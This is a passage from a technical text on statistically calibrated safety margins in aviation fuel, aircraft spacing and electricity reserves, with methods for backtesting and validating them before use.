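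Dispatchers have less reason to add fuel for a risk that the statistical margin already covers. The margin is calculated from records that include routine delays, so adding fuel for those delays counts them twice. Lothaller and colleagues cite an internal analysis that found discretionary fuel on 11.6% of flights, with only 4.5% typically used.

One way to try to avoid double counting is to show crews what the model has already taken into account. The SHAP tool does this by dividing a prediction among its inputs. For one Boeing 737 flight, it started from an average margin of 5.6 minutes and added 1.4 for gusts, 1.2 for wind speed and 1.5 for the route's usual delays. Other, smaller adjustments brought the total to 8.3 minutes. A pilot worried about wind can see that the margin already includes it. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025)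 instead searches for readable formulas that predict the median and the 90% quantile of fuel use on flights between two locations. Whether either kind of explanation leads crews to carry less fuel remains untested.

Replaying old flights can't settle that question or show what crews would do with less fuel on board. Crews might divert earlier or spend less time holding.

Forecasts poorly capture the fuel used in the final part of a flight. Süülker (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Aircraft Time in Flight Information Regions with Quantile Regression*, predicted before departure how long flights would spend in the airspace around Amsterdam. The data covered about 280,000 arrivals, split between training and testing. The model's average error was 33% lower than the current method's, but it explained only a third of the variation. Its largest underestimates came mainly from wrong weather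 forecasts and from air traffic control instructions that it couldn't anticipate.

### Buffers on final approach

Landing aircraft need a minimum separation, and controllers add a buffer because the gap changes on the way down. It shrinks if the aircraft behind is faster.

Let *D* be the time between the two aircraft's turns onto final approach, and let *T*₁ and *T*₂ be the times that the leader and the follower then take to reach the runway. They arrive *D* + *T*₂ − *T*₁ apart. To keep a minimum separation *S* with probability 1 − *α*, the controller needs

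*D* ≥ *S* + the (1 − *α*) quantile of *T*₁ − *T*₂.

Suppose the minimum spacing is 90 seconds, the following aircraft is expected to be 10 seconds faster than the leader, and each aircraft's predicted time has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 8 seconds. If the errors are independent, a 26-second buffer gives 99% coverage, so the total spacing is 90 + 10 + 26 = 126 seconds. Adding a separate 99% margin for each aircraft would require a 37-second buffer and reduce capacity by about two landings an hour. Both aircraft often meet the same headwind, so their errors partly cancel and the buffer can be smaller than 26 seconds.

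*Probabilistic Prediction of Separation Buffer to Compensate for the Closing Effect* (Förster, Schultz and Fricke, 2021) uses a quantile forest to predict the whole distribution of how long an aircraft takes to fly from the turn onto final approach to the runway. It then converts that distribution into advice to the controller on how much time the aircraft should lose or gain.

In *Probabilistic Prediction of Estimated Time of Arrival*, Förster and Fricke (2024) compared a quantile forest with three neural networks on arrivals at Phoenix, Arizona. They trained the models on flights from 1 to 16 August 2022 and tested them on flights from 22 to 28 August. The best network, which predicts a mixture of normal distributions, beat the forest by only about 2% on a score for the whole distribution. Its intervals covered slightly too few arrivals in August and were far too narrow for flights from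 the first week of December.

Although the training set had 954,056 records, they were positions five seconds apart along each flight, all from 16 summer days, so they contained no information about winter. Förster and Fricke conclude that a safety-critical system should err towards intervals that are too wide, and must recognise for each prediction when conditions are unfamiliar.

Aircraft also affect each other's landing times, because a controller who delays one may have to delay the next. *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction* (Kim, Yoon and Lee, 2025) therefore predicts distributions of landing times for several aircraft together, using traffic at Incheon in South Korea.

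### Shorter gaps when the wake has cleared

The minimum separation itself contains a safety margin. An aircraft's wings leave a pair of rotating vortices that can roll a following aircraft, and the fixed minimum allows for weather in which the vortices linger. In *Dynamic Pairwise Wake Vortex Separations for Arrivals Using Predictive Machine Learning Models*, Frigerio, De Visscher and colleagues tried to predict when a shorter gap would be safe at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport.

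The study used laser measurements of the wakes of about 24,000 flights, with 2016 data for training and 2017 data for testing. One set of quantile models predicts how long the vortices take to drift out of the following aircraft's path, and another predicts how long they take to weaken to a strength that current rules allow in bad conditions. The system uses the shorter of the two times, or the normal minimum if neither time is below it. It also rejects the drift prediction when another model predicts that the vortices may not clear the path, as in very light wind.

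The permitted miss rate for drift was 3%, because a vortex would have been in the follower's path that often at the existing minimum spacing. Actual encounters are less frequent because controllers usually leave more space than the minimum.

The system could shorten the gap for more than half of the flights, by 9 seconds on average. The reduction ranged from 3 seconds in a mild crosswind to 37 in a strong one. Not all of it would be usable, because some predicted gaps were only 20 to 40 seconds, less than radar separation and the time an aircraft spends on the runway would allow.

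The miss rate for drift stayed below 3% in every band of crosswind, which is a better check than an average across all bands. Frigerio and colleagues report the safety results for drift and weakening separately, but the combined rule uses the shorter of the two predictions. This tends to select predictions that are too low, so the rule needs its own test on the pairs of aircraft whose gaps it shortens.

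### Conformal methods in air traffic

None of these fuel and spacing models used conformal calibration, which still seems to be rare in the field. The closest example, *Probabilistic Forecasting of Inbound Demand Using Conformal Prediction* (Simons, 2026), deals with the number of arrivals rather than fuel or individual landing times. It used about two years of data and combined CQR with adaptive conformal inference to put intervals around the Dutch air traffic control service's existing forecasts.

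The quantile-based method scored 25.1% better than margins based on past error statistics, on a measure that penalises both wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. Updating the intervals after each outcome kept coverage closer to the 90% target than calibrating once, and made the intervals slightly narrower. In a replay of past traffic with forecasts made 150 minutes ahead, some decision thresholds produced fewer false alarms and fewer missed overloads than the existing forecast.

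An airline could update its fuel margins in the same way, because it learns each flight's fuel burn within hours. The airline that Lothaller and colleagues studied had about 620 flights a day in the holdout, so 98% coverage would give it about 12 misses a day to learn from. But flights that leave together can meet the same storm, and the airline would learn of the first few misses too late to add fuel to the others already in the air.

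## Electricity reserves

A power grid operator has to match supply and demand at every moment, and it plans for this using forecasts. It mainly plans for net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output, and meets it with power plants, batteries and imports that it can control. If the forecast for an evening hour is 25,000 MW of demand, 3,000 MW of wind and 2,000 MW of solar, forecast net load is 20,000 MW. If demand then turns out 300 MW higher and wind 700 MW lower, the operator needs another 1,000 MW within minutes.

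Operating reserves are the capacity that the grid operator keeps ready for errors in the net load forecast. They are a safety margin in both directions, because power plants must also be able to reduce their output when net load falls below the forecast. If reserves run out, the operator may have to cut off customers. Unneeded reserves cost money and often keep gas plants running.

### California's percentile of past errors

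The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the grid for most of California and a real-time market that 23 areas in western North America share. It uses the same margin for two purposes. First, the market keeps enough flexible capacity free to cover forecast errors in the next interval. Second, before each hour, every area must show that it can meet its expected change in net load, plus the margin, without help from its neighbours. An area that fails this test usually can't increase its imports through the market.

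Until February 2023, CAISO set its margins from percentiles of past forecast errors. For each hour of a weekday, it used the errors from the same hour on the previous 40 weekdays. For weekends, it used the previous 20 weekend days. The 97.5th percentile set the upward margin and the 2.5th set the downward one, so together they should have covered 95% of errors. This is the depot's pooled percentile, calculated separately for each hour and type of day. The calculation did not use the day's forecast, so an error from a very windy day could set the margin for a calm one.

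The grid operator CAISO argued in *Flexible Ramping Product Refinements Initiative Appendix C* (2020) that forecasts of load, wind and solar can help predict the size of the forecast error. Solar errors, for example, are largest when the forecast is in the middle of its range, which usually means partly cloudy skies, and smaller when it is close to zero or full output.

### The mosaic regression

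On 1 February 2023 CAISO switched to a two-stage method called mosaic quantile regression. Jeong (2023), in *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty*, describes how it works. Jeong wrote the review for CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring, which examines the performance of the operator's markets. For the upward margin in the 15-minute market, the steps were:

1. For each area and hour, collect forecasts and errors from the past 180 days, keeping weekdays and weekends separate. The error is the change between the 15-minute market's forecast and the later five-minute market's forecast.
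2. Fit three quantile regressions, one each for load, wind and solar. Each predicts an extreme error from the forecast *X* with a curve of the form *aX*² + *bX* + *c*. The extremes that matter are high load, low wind and low solar.
3. Combine the three predictions into a single number, the mosaic variable.
4. Fit another quantile regression, which predicts the 97.5% quantile of the net load error from the mosaic variable and its square.
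5. Put the current forecasts through all four equations to get the margin.

The formula for the mosaic variable is

*M* = *N*_H − (*L*_H − *W*_H − *S*_H) + (*L*_Q − *W*_Q − *S*_Q),

where *N*, *L*, *W* and *S* stand for net load, load, wind and solar, H marks a percentile of past errors and Q marks a prediction from step 2. Adding the three predictions alone would overstate the total, because load, wind and solar seldom all go wrong at once. Suppose the past percentiles are 800 MW for load, −500 for wind and −700 for solar, which make 2,000 MW together, but the percentile for net load is only 1,500. The formula then subtracts 500 MW. If today's predictions are 800, −300 and −400, the mosaic variable is 1,500 − 500 = 1,000 MW.

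However, this adjustment does not affect the margin, because the same 500 MW applies to every case in the sample and the final regression's coefficients can absorb any constant shift. Jeong confirmed that the results were the same without the adjustment.

In CAISO's simulation of 2019, the method reduced the average margin in all six areas tested. California's average margin fell by 9%, from 603 to 547 MW, while coverage fell from 96.7% to 96.1%. Jeong reports that the data used to select the model contained a mistake because forecasts from the wrong intervals were compared.

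### The market monitor's test

Jeong then tested the method on data from February to September 2023. The table covers the combined group of areas that passed the hourly test. Both methods used the same 180 days of past data, so the percentile method had a longer history than CAISO gave it in practice.

| Market and direction | Coverage, regression | Coverage, percentile | Average margin, regression | Average margin, percentile |
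|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute, upward | 96% | 97% | 1,367 MW | 1,510 MW |
| 15-minute, downward | 96% | 97% | 1,243 MW | 1,363 MW |
| 5-minute, upward | 97% | 97% | 258 MW | 267 MW |
| 5-minute, downward | 97% | 97% | 275 MW | 286 MW |

The 95% coverage target is for both directions together, so each direction should have 97.5% coverage. The table gives each direction separately, so 96% coverage there is too low. Both methods fell short in the 15-minute market. The regression missed about 4% of errors in each direction, or 8% in total, which is about 60% more than intended and leaves combined coverage of about 92%. The percentile method missed about 3% in each direction, for combined coverage of about 94%. These figures are rough because the table rounds coverage to whole percentages.

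The regression's upward margin was 9% smaller in the 15-minute market. If errors were normally distributed, moving from the 97th to the 96th percentile alone would reduce the margin by about 7%. Much of the reduction may therefore come from accepting more misses, as it did with airline fuel.

The regression reduced the upward margin less from 4 p.m. to 9 p.m., when solar output falls and demand peaks. Its average margin in those hours was 1,765 MW, only 2% below the percentile method's 1,801 MW. It missed slightly more often, and its misses were larger, averaging 424 MW compared with 375 MW for the percentile method.

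### Few tail observations, and limits on the output

A regression for a weekday hour had about 514 observations, and one for a weekend hour had about 205. Only 2.5% of these, about 13 on weekdays and 5 at weekends, lie beyond the 97.5% quantile. Jeong calls this count the effective sample size, and it's very small for fitting a curve with three coefficients. The observations also aren't independent, because each day supplies four 15-minute intervals and errors 15 minutes apart had a correlation of 0.78. One stormy hour could therefore provide several of the 13.

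Jeong found that only 35% of the model's coefficients differed significantly from zero. When the inputs do little to predict the error, quantile regression gives roughly the same answer as the plain percentile. That may be why the two methods' upward margins were similar, with a correlation of 0.75.

A quadratic curve can also give absurd results outside the range of its data. In summer, load forecasts were far above most of those in the previous 180 days, which led to extremely large margins. Before CAISO applied any limits, the results ranged from −870,000 to 400,000 MW. For comparison, the forecast load in CAISO's own area late one evening in July 2023 was about 35,000 MW.

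CAISO therefore limits the results in three ways:

- An hourly cap equals the 99th percentile of past errors for that hour over 180 days.
- A seasonal cap uses the past 90 days. It calculates the 99th percentile for each hour and takes the highest.
- A floor stops the margin from falling below zero.

The lower of the two caps applies. These limits remove absurd values but don't correct the coverage of the rest. They also prevent excessive margins better than inadequate ones, because the margin can't exceed the 99th percentile of past errors, even on days that require more, but can fall almost to zero. A floor at half the historical percentile, for example, would protect better against shortages.

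CAISO's method also has no conformal step. Adding one would have raised average coverage, but it wouldn't have made the curve more reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

### The case for a predictable margin

Jeong recommended that CAISO consider returning to the percentile method until it had a better model, partly because an area that must pass an hourly test needs to know in advance how much capacity to arrange, and the regression's margin varied a lot from hour to hour. Jeong compared the test's margin to a reserve that all areas agree to hold, since the margin doesn't come from a reliability standard or a comparison of costs. A simple formula based on each area's load, wind and solar would let the areas plan ahead.

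Jeong considered a detailed model more useful when CAISO buys reserves in the market, where the amount it will pay for each extra megawatt depends on the probability of needing it, much as in the newsvendor rule. Jeong therefore recommended a separate model for each use.

In February 2024, CAISO's director of short-term forecasting replied in *Briefing on mosaic quantile regression analysis* (Motley, 2024), saying that the regression captured actual errors better overall and that its lower average margins reduced costs. Motley acknowledged that coverage was slightly below the 95% target for both directions together, which fits the calculation above. Coverage was worse at weekends because 180 days contain only about 51 weekend days and holidays.

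CAISO kept the regression but changed its data. It stopped separating weekdays from weekends, which raised the number of tail observations to about 18 for each hour. Since 14 August 2024, the 180 days have been the previous 90 days and the 90 days that followed the same date a year earlier. A model for 1 July is now fitted to data from this year's spring and last year's summer, so high summer loads are less likely to fall outside its data. Motley also listed two ideas for making margins more predictable: limiting hourly changes in the model's inputs and publishing future margins in advance.

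### A model fitted to a shorter forecast horizon

CAISO's *Western Energy Imbalance Market Resource Sufficiency Evaluation Metrics Report covering Q1 2026* (2026) gives the market monitor's results for the regression and percentile methods. In the hourly test, the regression's coverage for both directions together was between 90% and 94% in all 23 areas according to the results table, but between 84% and 95% according to the accompanying text. The percentile method would have had slightly better coverage in most areas, usually with larger margins. In CAISO's area, the regression's average upward margin was 1,158 MW with 92% coverage, compared with 1,297 MW and 94% for the percentile method.

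The caps reduced the calculated margin in about 9% of intervals, averaged across areas, and the floor raised it in fewer than 1%. On days that are unusually hard to predict, a correct 97.5% quantile could exceed the 99th percentile of past errors. The caps therefore remove both the regression's mistakes and some of the variation it was meant to provide.

One reason for the low coverage is that the test looks further ahead than the model does. CAISO fits the regression to errors in forecasts made 45 to 55 minutes ahead. The hourly test uses forecasts made further ahead for each successive quarter of the hour:

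| Quarter of the hour | Minutes from forecast to real time |
|---|---|
| First | 47.5 to 57.5 |
| Second | 62.5 to 72.5 |
| Third | 77.5 to 87.5 |
| Fourth | 92.5 to 102.5 |

Forecasts made further ahead have larger errors, but the model doesn't account for this, and coverage fell from the start of the hour to the end. If the variance of the errors grew in proportion to lead time, a margin with 95% coverage at 50 minutes would have only about 84% in the fourth quarter of the hour. Fitting a separate margin for each lead time would fix this. CAISO was still using the shorter-range model more than two years after Jeong recommended a separate one for this test.

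The margin for the combined group of areas had a similar mismatch. CAISO sometimes has to fit the regression before it knows which areas have passed the test, and then applies it to forecasts for a different group. If it fits a model to 22 areas and applies it to 23, the result no longer matches the historical data. A change in June 2024 reduced this problem, but it later grew again. In March 2026, the groups differed in 17% of the first intervals of each hour and 6% of the second intervals.

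These weaknesses rarely affected whether an area passed. Only one area failed any part of the test in more than 1% of intervals during the quarter. These low failure rates are weak evidence that the margins were large enough, because a margin that is too small makes the test easier to pass.

### The day-ahead reserve and its 90th percentile

On 1 May 2026 CAISO introduced a day-ahead market that other areas can join and a new product, imbalance reserve, which is capacity bought a day ahead to cover later changes in the net load forecast. CAISO had planned to buy enough to cover errors from the 2.5th percentile (downward) to the 97.5th (upward), but it launched with the 10th and 90th, which lowered the target coverage from 95% to 80%.

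Staff of the California Public Utilities Commission, the state's utility regulator, estimated that lowering the reserve target from the 97.5th to the 90th percentile of forecast errors reduced reserves by 30% to 40%. This is close to the 35% reduction expected for normally distributed errors. Under the newsvendor rule, the change lowers the implied ratio of shortage cost to surplus cost from 39 to 9.

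Some participants thought the new settings went too far. The California Energy Storage Alliance, a trade group, accepted them for the launch in its *Comments on 4/16 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group Meeting* (2026) but warned that they would undermine the product. CAISO had also loosened rules meant to ensure that batteries and other suppliers could deliver the reserve. The group feared that operators would stop trusting the reserve and keep adding capacity manually, which might cost more than the savings.

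The regulator's staff, commenting alongside the California Energy Storage Alliance, argued that even the 90th percentile was too high. They pointed to the extra capacity that operators had added by hand in 2024:

| Percentile of errors covered by the adjustment | Share of hours |
|---|---|
| 97.5th | 3% |
| 75th | 29% |
| 50th | 20% |
| No adjustment | 48% |

The staff also argued that customers could pay twice, because many power plants already have contracts that require them to offer their capacity. They estimated from five days of trial runs that the new day-ahead products would cost $508 million a year, compared with projected benefits of $100 million to $200 million for CAISO's area from the wider market. The figures for 2024 show how much capacity operators chose to add, but not how often it would have been enough.

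San Diego Gas & Electric and a group of six cities objected that a new operating procedure would bring back the 97.5th percentile on high-load days, which the cities understood to mean days with a forecast peak above 42,000 MW. A higher percentile makes sense on such days if a shortage would do more harm, but the utility saw no proof that the benefits would justify the cost.

In CAISO's *Comments on Day-Ahead Market Enhancements Configurable Parameters Working Group Presentation* (2026), the market monitor supported a low starting level and recommended going below the 90th percentile if prices proved too high. It also suggested letting the percentile vary by area and market stage, because areas outside California may lack similar capacity contracts.

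*Department of Market Monitoring report* (Hildebrandt, 2026) puts payments for imbalance reserve in the first three months, May to July, at $10.6 million, or about $42 million a year at that rate. Reliability capacity, which CAISO buys in a later step, cost another $10.3 million a month. At these rates, the two would cost about $166 million a year, a third of the staff's estimate.

Operators also made fewer adjustments by hand, contrary to the storage group's fears. They made none in May, and their adjustments in July averaged 125 MW, down from 835 MW a year earlier. Hildebrandt's memo doesn't give the reserve's coverage, so it is unclear whether the 90th percentile was the right choice.

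### Daily reserves in Belgium and Britain

Grid operators in Belgium and Britain have also studied reserves that change with the forecast. *Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves* (De Vos, Stevens and colleagues) simulated the switch to such reserves for Belgium, and *Dynamic Reserve Setting* (Evans, Kalair and colleagues, 2022) tested a model on past data for Britain. The table shows their results for upward reserves beside California's.

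| | Coverage, old method | Coverage, new method | Average reserve, old | Average reserve, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15-minute market | 97% | 96% | 1,510 MW | 1,367 MW |
| Belgium, simulated for 2020 | 99.93% | 99.90% | 1,417 MW | 1,365 MW |
| Britain, 4 hours ahead | 97.34% | 99.57% | 3,536 MW | 3,546 MW |

#### Belgium

Elia, Belgium's grid operator, used to set its reserves once a year, with a 99.9% coverage target. The method that De Vos and colleagues tested sets them each day for the next day's four-hour blocks. It treats two kinds of risk separately:

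1. A clustering algorithm sorts past periods by forecast wind, solar, demand and other conditions, and estimates the distribution of imbalances for each cluster.
2. A simulation of hundreds of years estimates the risk that power plants or a cable to Britain will fail, given the next day's expected schedules.
3. The two distributions are combined into one for the total imbalance, and its 99.9% quantile sets the reserve.

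Outages have to be simulated because they are too rare for a few years of records to show their distribution. They matter a great deal in Belgium, where the largest nuclear units supplied about 1,000 MW each and peak demand was about 13,000 MW. De Vos and colleagues' method combines the outage risk with a full distribution of forecast errors, so they didn't use a neural network that predicts the 99.9% quantile directly.

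The daily method's upward reserve ranged from 1,270 to 1,616 MW. On average it was only 4% below the yearly reserve, but it spread the risk more evenly. In the fifth of periods that the daily method rated riskiest, coverage was 99.89%, compared with 99.86% for the yearly reserve. In the fifth it rated least risky, coverage was 99.91% for the daily reserve and 99.96% for the yearly one.

Such small differences depend on few misses. If each quarter-hour of the test year counts once, the riskiest fifth had about eight misses with the daily reserve and ten with the yearly one. Another version, based on the most similar past periods, had no advantage in its riskiest fifth, where both reserves had 99.84% coverage. De Vos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at lower targets, such as 99%, where misses are more common, and found a clearer benefit. They estimated that the system would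 save €2.5 million to €3 million a year and cost €0.85 million to €1.1 million to develop and run.

Elia later adopted the approach. An explanatory note to its operating rules includes an annex on the machine-learning algorithms (Elia, 2023). In a consultation report the same year, Elia proposed a fallback procedure in case its new daily method for automatic reserves had technical problems (Elia, 2023). It proposed another version of the rules in December 2024 (Elia, 2024).

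#### Britain

Evans and colleagues trained gradient-boosted quantile models to predict the reserve Britain would need 1 to 24 hours ahead. The inputs included wind forecasts, time of day and demand. The operator's existing method, which it updated twice a year, left too little reserve in 2.66% of half-hours, or about 466 a year. The new model reduced this to 0.43%, or about 75 a year, with almost the same average reserve. The largest shortfall fell from 4,406 to 1,490 MW.

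The comparison isn't like for like, because the new model used a different definition of the reserve needed. For example, it left out changes caused by the operator's own trades. Evans and colleagues also chose the test days at random from the same years as the training days, so the model was trained on days close to each test day, an advantage the operator didn't have when it set its reserves.

The model also missed its target of one shortfall in 365 half-hours, or 0.27%. In one test, the 24-hour model's reserve was too small in 0.71% of half-hours. A constant reserve came slightly closer to the target than the machine-learning models did, although it was larger on average. Flexible quantile models usually undercover in this way, and Evans and colleagues left the operator to adjust the quantile level.

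The researchers used SHAP, the same tool used to divide an airline's fuel margin among its causes, to help control-room engineers trust the model. For one half-hour in June 2021, SHAP started from a typical reserve of 3,553 MW, added 473 MW for expected output from small wind farms, and subtracted 114 MW for the time of day. Smaller adjustments brought the total to 3,995 MW.

The operator, now called NESO, later reported that the tool could reduce reserves by an average of 300 MW. NESO's pre-2025 web page *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* doesn't give the miss rate that would go with that reduction. NESO planned to run the tool alongside its existing one for up to a year before using it in daily operations.

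## Testing a calculated margin and guarding against its failure

NESO's plan to run its new tool beside the old one is a sensible precaution, because good results on old records don't prove that a margin is ready for use. An operator that wants to replace a fixed buffer should be able to show that:

- on later cases, misses are no more common than the target allows, both overall and in the hardest conditions
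- misses don't come so close together, or run so large, that the backup can't absorb them
- the margin works with the forecasts that planners actually have when they decide
- planners have a safe alternative if the calculation fails

### Backtesting in time order

Banks have a similar problem with value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only, say, 1% of days. Danielsson (2025), in *Financial Risk Forecasting*, notes that checking such forecasts as they come true would take a long time. Risk managers therefore backtest them, which means checking how the model would have performed over a past period. For a safety margin, a backtest in time order has four steps:

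1. Pick a past date, and fit and calibrate the model using only the records available on that date. Use the weather forecasts issued at the time, not the weather that followed.
2. Calculate the margin for every case in the next month.
3. Record each miss and its size.
4. Add that month to the records, refit the model as the operator would in practice, and repeat.

Splitting the records by date rather than at random keeps every test case later than the training data. Changing the model after seeing the results would still make the test too easy, because the operator would then have used the test data to choose the model. The operator should therefore fix the model, the target and the pass mark in advance, and keep the most recent records for one final test.

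### The binomial test of coverage

If misses are independent and each case has probability *α* of a miss, the number of misses in *N* cases follows a binomial distribution. With a 10% target miss rate, the expected number of misses in 100 runs is 10, and the chance of 16 or more is about 4%, so the depot could reject the margin if it counts at least 16.

| Test runs | Misses needed to reject | Chance of rejecting a correct margin | Chance of rejecting a margin with a 15% miss rate |
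|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 4% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 117 | 4% | over 99% |

With 100 runs, a margin that fails half as often again as it should is more likely to pass than not.

According to Ziggel, Berens and colleagues, Kupiec proposed one of the first formal tests of this kind for banks in 1995. For *M* misses, the statistic given in *kupiec-methods function*, a software manual, is equivalent to

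LR = 2[*M* ln((*M*/*N*)/*α*) + (*N* − *M*) ln((1 − *M*/*N*)/(1 − *α*))].

A likelihood-ratio test compares the probability of the results at the observed miss rate with their probability at the target rate. A test statistic above 3.84 rejects the target rate at the 5% level. With 100 runs and a 10% target, 17 or more misses lead to rejection, as do 4 or fewer. Too few misses mean the margin is larger than necessary, so an operator concerned only with safety can use a one-sided test that rejects only when there are too many.

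### How many cases it takes to show a low miss rate

Both tests presume that the margin is adequate until the data show otherwise, so a short test favours the new margin. A safety case should reverse this and require evidence that the miss rate is below a limit *p*. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of *n* independent cases without a miss would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 5%, so

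*n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*.

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These cases are in addition to those used for training and calibration. Testing for a miss rate of at most 0.1% requires 2,995 cases if there are no misses, about 4,740 if there is one, and about 6,300 if there are two. Good margins often fail the test that allows no misses. A margin with a true miss rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has about a 78% chance of at least one miss in 2,995 cases.

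A depot with 20 runs a day would need five months to collect 2,995 runs. Collecting that many from storm days alone, which make up 5% of days, would take about eight years.

### Clustered misses and dependent data

A margin can meet its target miss rate even when its misses cluster together. Suppose the depot has 100 misses in about 1,000 runs, exactly its 10% target. After a miss, the next run also misses 35 times out of 100. After a covered run, the next one misses 65 times out of 900, or 7%. Kupiec's statistic is zero, a perfect score, even though a run is about five times as likely to miss after a miss as after a covered run.

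Ziggel and colleagues credit Christoffersen (1998) with adding a test for such clusters. It compares the probability of the sequence under a single miss rate with its probability under two rates, one after a miss and one after a covered case. In this example the statistic is about 54, far above the critical value of 3.84. The two statistics can also be combined into one test, whose result the software manual *backtest-tests* compares with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The cluster test uses only neighbouring cases, so it might not detect a margin that fails every Monday. Other tests use the waiting times between misses.

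Dependent data weaken both tests. If 20 runs a day share the same weather and their misses have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the total number of misses is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large as the binomial formula assumes. A thousand runs then provide about as much information as 208 independent ones, and the chance of rejecting a correct margin at 117 misses rises from 4% to about 20%. Dependence also makes a record without misses weaker evidence. The European airline with about 620 flights a day could collect 2,995 flights in five days, but the weather might have been calm on all five. In the extreme case, where all of a day's runs succeed or fail together, the depot would need 2,995 days without a miss instead of 2,995 runs.

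The test for clusters is also less reliable when forecasts overlap. If a planner predicts the next six hours every hour, one unexpected storm can cause six misses in a row, even if the margin is as good as possible. To correct both tests, analysts can treat each day or storm as a single case, or resample whole days to estimate how much the number of misses varies.

### Extrapolating to rarer events

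An operator may need a margin for events too rare to appear in its records. Extreme-value theory estimates their size from the largest errors that did occur. The usual method sets a high threshold *u* and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which errors exceed it:

Pr(*Y* − *u* > *y* | *Y* > *u*) = (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*).

Here *σ* sets the scale of the excesses and *ξ* the shape of the tail. With *ξ* = 0 the formula becomes an exponential curve, and larger values give a heavier tail. For a wide range of distributions, this formula becomes accurate as the threshold rises. If a share *ζ* of cases exceeds *u*, the margin exceeded with probability *p* is

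*u* + (*σ*/*ξ*)[(*ζ*/*p*)^*ξ* − 1].

Suppose 50 of the depot's 1,000 overruns exceed 15 minutes, and *σ* is 5 minutes.

| Shape *ξ* | Margin exceeded once in 1,000 runs | Margin exceeded once in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 min | 46 min |
| 0.2 | 45 min | 77 min |
| 0.4 | 62 min | 153 min |

With 50 excesses and an estimated shape of 0.2, the standard error of the shape is about 0.17, so the data are compatible with every row. In practice *σ* would change along with *ξ*, which would bring the rows somewhat closer together, but the once-in-10,000 margin would still be very uncertain.

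The method also assumes that the threshold is high enough, that the excesses are independent and that conditions stay the same. The depot can make the excesses less dependent by keeping only the largest from each storm. The assumption that the same causes produce both large and extreme errors is harder to justify. If the 50 long overruns all came from slow traffic, they contain no information about a bridge closure that delays a van by four hours.

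### A flight-test monitor validated in simulation

Researchers can also simulate rare failures. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) does this for a monitor that warns test pilots to abandon a manoeuvre. The pilots fly aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain, so the researchers varied the simulated aircraft at random. In each run, the pilot pushed the rudder fully one way for a second, then fully the other way for a second. A run counted as unsafe if sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and the monitor had to warn the pilot at least 0.25 seconds before that.

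The monitor works in three steps:

1. A linear model uses the three latest readings to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead.
2. The monitor measures whether this prediction is closer to those from past unsafe runs or past safe ones.
3. It gives a warning if the resulting score passes a threshold. Conformal prediction sets that threshold so that at most a chosen share of unsafe runs go without a timely warning.

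Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from 10 separate data sets, each with 50 unsafe runs, and tested it on 500 trajectories. The average miss rate stayed below the target at every level they tried. The monitor also gave fewer false alarms than three of the four alternatives. The fourth, which compared the predicted sideways acceleration with the known limit, gave even fewer false alarms, but its miss rate went slightly above the target. The monitor is more general and would be more useful where no one can write the safety limit as a simple formula.

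With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%. The test runs came from the same simulator as the calibration runs, so they confirm that the calibration works but not that the simulator behaves like a real aircraft. No pilot took part, and people typically need about a quarter of a second just to react to a signal. Feldman and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and suggest adding models of how pilots respond.

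### Running the new margin in parallel

In a parallel run, the operator calculates the new margin for every live case and records it before the outcome is known, but keeps planning with the old buffer. This tests for problems that a backtest can miss, such as late weather data or a value entered in the wrong units. EASA recommends such an overlap period for AI systems used in aviation training in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024).

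A parallel run can't show how people would behave with the new margin. Drivers may work faster in shorter slots, and the fuel that dispatchers add for storms can hide how much a flight would have needed. The run must also last a full year to cover every season.

The operator can then introduce the margin in stages. At first, the depot could use the old buffer or the new margin, whichever is larger. This protects wet runs better immediately, without reducing the buffer for dry ones. Next, it could allow smaller margins for the kinds of run that have passed their own tests.

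### Minimum margins and a way back

The same EASA guidance describes a tool with several such safeguards. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, developed the tool for spacing aircraft on final approach. A headwind slows aircraft over the ground, so a fixed distance between them takes longer to fly and fewer can land. The tool instead keeps a minimum time between aircraft and shows controllers the matching distance on their screens. One model predicts how long the following aircraft will take, and others add buffers for the uncertainty.

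EUROCONTROL based its safety target on the existing rule, which sets fixed distances between aircraft. For each aircraft type, it measured the time gaps that those distances produce in light wind. With the new tool, no more than 1% of aircraft pairs may have a gap shorter than the 1% quantile of those measured gaps, no more than 10% may have one shorter than the 10% quantile, and no more than half may have one shorter than the median.

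EUROCONTROL doesn't have enough data to show that the models are safe for every combination of conditions. It therefore checks the error rates on separate data for each runway, wind condition, aircraft type, airline and some combinations of these. A group passes if both its error rate and the upper confidence limit on that rate are low enough, with a small tolerance. If a group doesn't pass, the tool uses a conservative model without machine learning. Without the tolerance, a group would need at least 299 pairs with no misses to meet the 1% limit at 95% confidence, so rare aircraft types would stay on the conservative model for years. With many groups tested, a few inadequate ones will probably pass by luck.

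The tool never sets the spacing below the radar minimum or the distance needed for the runway to clear. It also caps the wake spacing at the old fixed distance. California's caps on its reserve margins can remove protection on difficult days, but when this cap applies, the aircraft are still at least as far apart as the old rule required.

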